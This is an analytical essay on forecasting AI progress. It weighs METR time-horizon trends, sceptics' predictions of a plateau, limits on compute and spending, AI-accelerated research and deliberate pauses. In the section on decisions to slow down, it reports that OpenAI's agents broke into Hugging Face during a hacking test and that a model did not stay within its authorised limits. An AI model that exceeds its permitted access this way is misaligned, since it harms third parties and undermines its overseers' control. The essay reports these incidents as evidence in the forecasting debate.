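Estimates for two other systems, neither among the 15 in the paper, support the same conclusion. METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is about 6 hours, half its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. With Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the single sigmoid has clearly failed.

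The evidence against the two-component curve is less clear. Its forecasts are nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also well above METR's trend. Only results from the second half of 2026 can show which forecast is more accurate. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update still found exponential gains in some capabilities. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, although a sigmoid slows only gradually after its inflection point.

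Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in its hall of fame and presents the flattening curve as what the Wharton team thought likely. But Ge and colleagues described a plateau only as a competing hypothesis, called continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that new data should decide which model had forecast better. They were less careful in their conclusion, where they argued that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear". Judged by new data, as the team proposed, the critics were right about the single sigmoid, though they exaggerated how firmly the team had predicted it.

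### New doubts in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the sceptical arguments were narrower. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, but he calls the systems impressive and does not claim they have stopped improving. He points out that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

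Another dispute was about whether progress had sped up. The blogger Zvi discusses this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Looking only at public models, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Zvi had long doubted this argument but thought it defensible. He says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, and that including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

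Infobae reports a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times for that estimate, which uses Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. METR warned that such an index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot examine the unreleased models, so anyone who still sees a single jump in the public data is not ignoring evidence they could have checked.

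Companies also kept releasing better systems. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Most of the improvement was in cost, which someone looking only at the score would miss.

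### Did the same people dismiss the trend repeatedly?

Most of the people who said AI had stalled appear here only once. The Wharton team published one paper, and Newport reacted to one release. The journalists who wrote about pretraining in November 2024 were reporting what employees had told them. Sutskever spoke of the limits of scaling in both 2024 and 2025, but each time he expected progress to continue by other means.

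Marcus is the exception. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. Together with his claims of 2022, 2024 and 2025, these form a long series of dated statements from one person, which meets one of the four conditions for serial dismissal.

The other conditions are harder to apply. Marcus did not specify which measure of progress would slow at the wall, or to what rate, so readers cannot say exactly when he was wrong. His warnings all came too early if the wall means the end of large gains from deep learning on reasoning benchmarks, but none has failed yet if it means that scaling alone will not produce AGI. He can also argue that reasoning models that write and run code are closer to the hybrid systems he recommended than to the merely scaled-up networks he criticised.

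Setbacks also explain only some of Marcus's warnings. In 2024 and 2025 he was responding to disappointing news, but he gave an earlier warning in 2012, when deep learning was just beginning its revival. He already assumed that deep learning would hit a wall, much as the IEA kept assuming a flat solar market, and disappointing releases later gave him new evidence and a larger audience.

In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included reliably answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but the tasks and the date are specific enough for others to judge the result.

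## Where the comparison between AI and the earlier cases fails

Forecasters underestimated solar power for two decades, but that doesn't make today's doubts about AI wrong. AI differs from solar power and elections in several ways. Some of these differences are reasons to doubt that the trend will continue, and others are reasons to expect that it will.

### Inferring capability from tasks

Officials can count votes and analysts can add up installed solar capacity, but METR has to infer AI capability from performance on tasks its staff selected. The choice of tasks can therefore change the trend it measures.

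Nguyen and Fithian examined this inference in October 2026. METR's usual model assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, α is the system's ability, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures.

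The correction matters most for systems of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because f is nearly flat there. The two models give almost the same results for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's ability directly, on a suitable scale, the points almost matched those on METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where human time is a misleading unit for it.

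Future readings are less secure, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take people more than 30 hours. Suppose that AI ability improves steadily and the horizon doubles every four months. If difficulty starts to rise twice as fast with each doubling of the time a task takes people, the horizon will double only every eight months, even though AI is improving as quickly as before. If difficulty rises half as fast, the horizon will double every two months. A bend in the chart in either direction could therefore come from a change in how difficulty rises with task length, rather than a change in the pace of AI progress.

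Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Even with the added tasks, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mix of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For recent systems, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

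METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but it can't do so indefinitely. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicts that building and timing such tasks will become exponentially harder and the results less meaningful. Unlike METR's tasks, most work that takes a person 16 hours or more is not self-contained. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

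These errors are too small to explain the whole trend. The horizon rose at least 240-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and a constant twofold error would shift the dates by only one doubling time. But the errors could easily hide a slowdown of a few months, or create the appearance of one.

### Limits on computing power and money

AI's inputs may run into limits sooner than solar power's did because they are growing faster. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year. Solar installations grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 2001 and 2010. An industry with room to grow a hundredfold would use up that room in about 11 years at solar's rate, but in little more than three at AI's.

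More recent estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and, for the last three rows, its *AI scaling* page (updated November 2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4 times |
| The world's AI computing power, 2025 | about 3 times |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | about 2.5 times |
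| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total.

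The total amount of computing power depends on spending. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading companies can't take a larger share of the total, computing power can grow 4 times a year only if spending more than doubles annually, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

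Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current growth in computing power, investment, data and energy can continue until 2030. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, and then not much faster than hardware improves.

Electricity and construction may cause delays earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW of power and cost $200 billion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that xAI built its Colossus data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site, at more than 1,500 megawatts, will take four to five years. Companies can build several sites at once, but then they have to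 pay for the next one before they know what the last one achieved.

A limit can also come from how a company divides its budget. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing spending. A company can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget only while that share is small.

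These arguments are better than a general feeling that growth has to stop, because they include a cause and a rough date. But they imply slower growth in an input, not an end to progress. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year and could train better systems with the computing power they already had.

### AI that speeds up AI research

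Unlike solar panels, AI systems already help to build their successors. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, progress at Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI.

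Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. But even a true twelvefold gain in productivity needn't speed up progress twelvefold. Suppose AI makes half of the research work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. The research then takes 54% as long as before, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double unless AI could also help with the other half.

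This could offset a shortage of computing power. Suppose computing power and better methods each contribute half of yearly progress. If the contribution from computing power halves, methods have to improve 1.5 times as fast to keep the total steady, which is a smaller speedup than METR estimated. However, researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage could slow both contributions.

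METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but according to Zvi, the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Naam describes work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so spending on staff or experiments could still have contributed. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI-assisted research will offset less of any slowdown than METR's figures suggest.

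### Decisions to slow down

Developers held back AI on purpose in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

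The companies stopped because of what their systems could do, so none of this is evidence of a technical limit. Pauses do affect forecasts, though, and the size of the effect depends on how long they last. If the horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave it about 8% below trend, a gap too small for METR to detect. A one-year halt would leave it at an eighth of the trend level.

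Withheld models also make AI progress look slower to the public than it is inside the companies. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. A quiet period may mean that progress is hidden from outsiders, as the Chinese divisions were in Korea.

Forecasters who concentrate on a trend can overlook how people will react to it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, gives an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Its author had expected a much larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns, not foreseeing how many people would stay at home by choice. A commenter calls this failure to anticipate reactions to danger "sleepwalk bias". Growth in solar power made panels cheaper, which encouraged more growth. Growth in AI similarly brings in money for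 more computing power, but it also alarms people who may try to stop it.

A forecast should therefore include the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2030 if companies go as fast as they can, and a 20% chance if governments impose a long slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance of reaching that level is 50%. The chance of a slowdown was hard to judge in 2026 because powerful people disagreed about whether there should be one. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

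People who expect rapid progress could also misuse this argument and blame every disappointing result on caution. The excuse is credible if the company announced the pause before the result, or if independent testers have seen a better unreleased model.

### Test scores and their effects

Engineers can estimate how much electricity a gigawatt of solar panels will produce, but nobody has a similar formula for converting an AI model's time horizon into lost jobs or scientific discoveries. Votes are a closer comparison because they don't translate predictably into power either, as when Hitler took office while his party's vote was falling.

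METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project, who work much more slowly than experienced staff. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. Even within METR's suite, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to success on any single task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

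Many uses require much more reliable systems, but high reliability is hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, so METR would have to put every system's 99% horizon at zero.

Using data from inside the companies, Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Requiring 80% success instead of about 50% therefore seems to make the tasks AI can complete about a tenth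 as long.

The same OpenAI data count against the view that only benchmark scores are rising. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself prove faster scientific progress, and that people often have to correct work that looks finished.

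Reinforcement learning probably explains this unevenness. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, according to Newsroom America. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

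Sceptics who doubt that AI is reliable or useful can therefore accept the whole curve, and another doubling of the horizon won't prove them wrong. But AI can also have effects earlier than average scores suggest, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while an employer needs good work every day. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

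### What the forecasters stand to gain

AI companies need investors to pay for computing power, so they benefit when people expect rapid growth. The IEA had no comparable interest in forecasting a flat solar market. A forecast of rapid progress from an AI company therefore deserves less weight than the same forecast from an organization with no such interest.

If a company would predict growth whether or not it expected any, its prediction is almost no evidence for or against growth. Outsiders need data they can check, and the companies differ in how much they publish. OpenAI reports its agents' failures by type of task. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers. This reason is plausible, but a company that has just sold shares to the public also gains from a favourable account that outsiders cannot test.

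The earlier cases also show that neutral forecasters can repeat the same errors for years, as the IEA and the UN did despite having little to gain from them. A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but past forecasts are usually a better guide than interests to how accurate the next one will be.

### When failed warnings count

Critics of AI safety warnings sometimes argue that because earlier models turned out to be harmless, the people who worried about them should be ignored when they worry about the next one. Scott Alexander answers this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient stops listening to the warnings, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

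We can add numbers to this example. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,000 mg:

| Dose | Chance that it kills, if the patient survived the previous doses |
|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% |
| 250 mg | 8% |
| 500 mg | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% |

The patient has a 75% chance of surviving the first three doses, so a doctor who understands the drug perfectly will usually give three warnings that don't come true. Surviving those doses lowers the chance that 1,000 mg is lethal from 50% to 33%, but the next dose is still more dangerous than any before it.

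Alexander applies this to the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have required tests of models above a certain size. Some opponents pointed out that people had feared models trained with 10²³ operations, and then 10²⁴, but these models did no harm. In his view, this shows only that the threshold for danger is higher. He thinks it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so each larger model is worth checking.

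Repeated failures should count if the person who gave the warnings was confident. Suppose we think it equally likely that a danger has the stated chance of occurring each time and that it has no chance at all. If nothing happens, the probability that the warning was justified falls as follows:

| Stated chance each time | After three safe trials | After ten safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
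| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Failed predictions should also count against a warning when there is no reason for the risk to rise. Alexander's example is someone who predicts before every American election that a Republican victory will end democracy. A drug has to become toxic at some dose, but a party may never seize power, so each failed prediction makes the next less credible. If a warning gives a threshold, it fails when a system passes that threshold and nothing happens. People who warn about AI can make their claims testable by saying which capability would be dangerous and how likely they think the next model is to have it.

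The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the danger depends on capability, at least for hacking. The critics' argument would be strongest if the danger did not depend on capability at all, because Alexander's comparison with a dose would then fail.

By the same reasoning, some people who doubt the AI trend have not made a mistake. If growth continues for five years, someone who gave it a 10% chance of stopping each year was not wrong, but someone who predicted each year that it would most likely stop was wrong five times. The IEA in effect made the second kind of forecast about growth in solar installations.

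### Extrapolation without a cause

A more basic objection is that a trend line doesn't explain what causes the growth. Past growth continues only if its cause does, so a forecaster who can't identify the cause has no good reason to extend the line. Extending it anyway can quickly lead to absurd results. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that Epoch puts at about 80-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $192 trillion, more than the output of the world economy.

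In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replies that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is just as uninformative if nobody says when. Any data are compatible with a ceiling at an unknown height. Alexander argues that someone who claims AI will never reach a dangerous level must either present a model that accounts for planned data centres and improving methods, and explain where existing models go wrong, or treat AI as a mystery and explain why they don't use Lindy's law, which implies that the trend will probably last for years.

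The reply shifts some of the burden of proof to the doubters, but it doesn't justify simple extrapolation. Lindy's law gives very different answers depending on the start date, and Alexander himself says that understanding the process is the best way to predict when it will change. For AI, growth in computing power is a partial explanation of the trend, and later data can test it. If capabilities slow down while the leading companies are still quadrupling their computing power each year, and no pause explains the slowdown, the sceptics will have evidence of a technical limit. If capabilities keep rising at the same rate after growth in computing power has slowed, AI-assisted research or better methods will have compensated.
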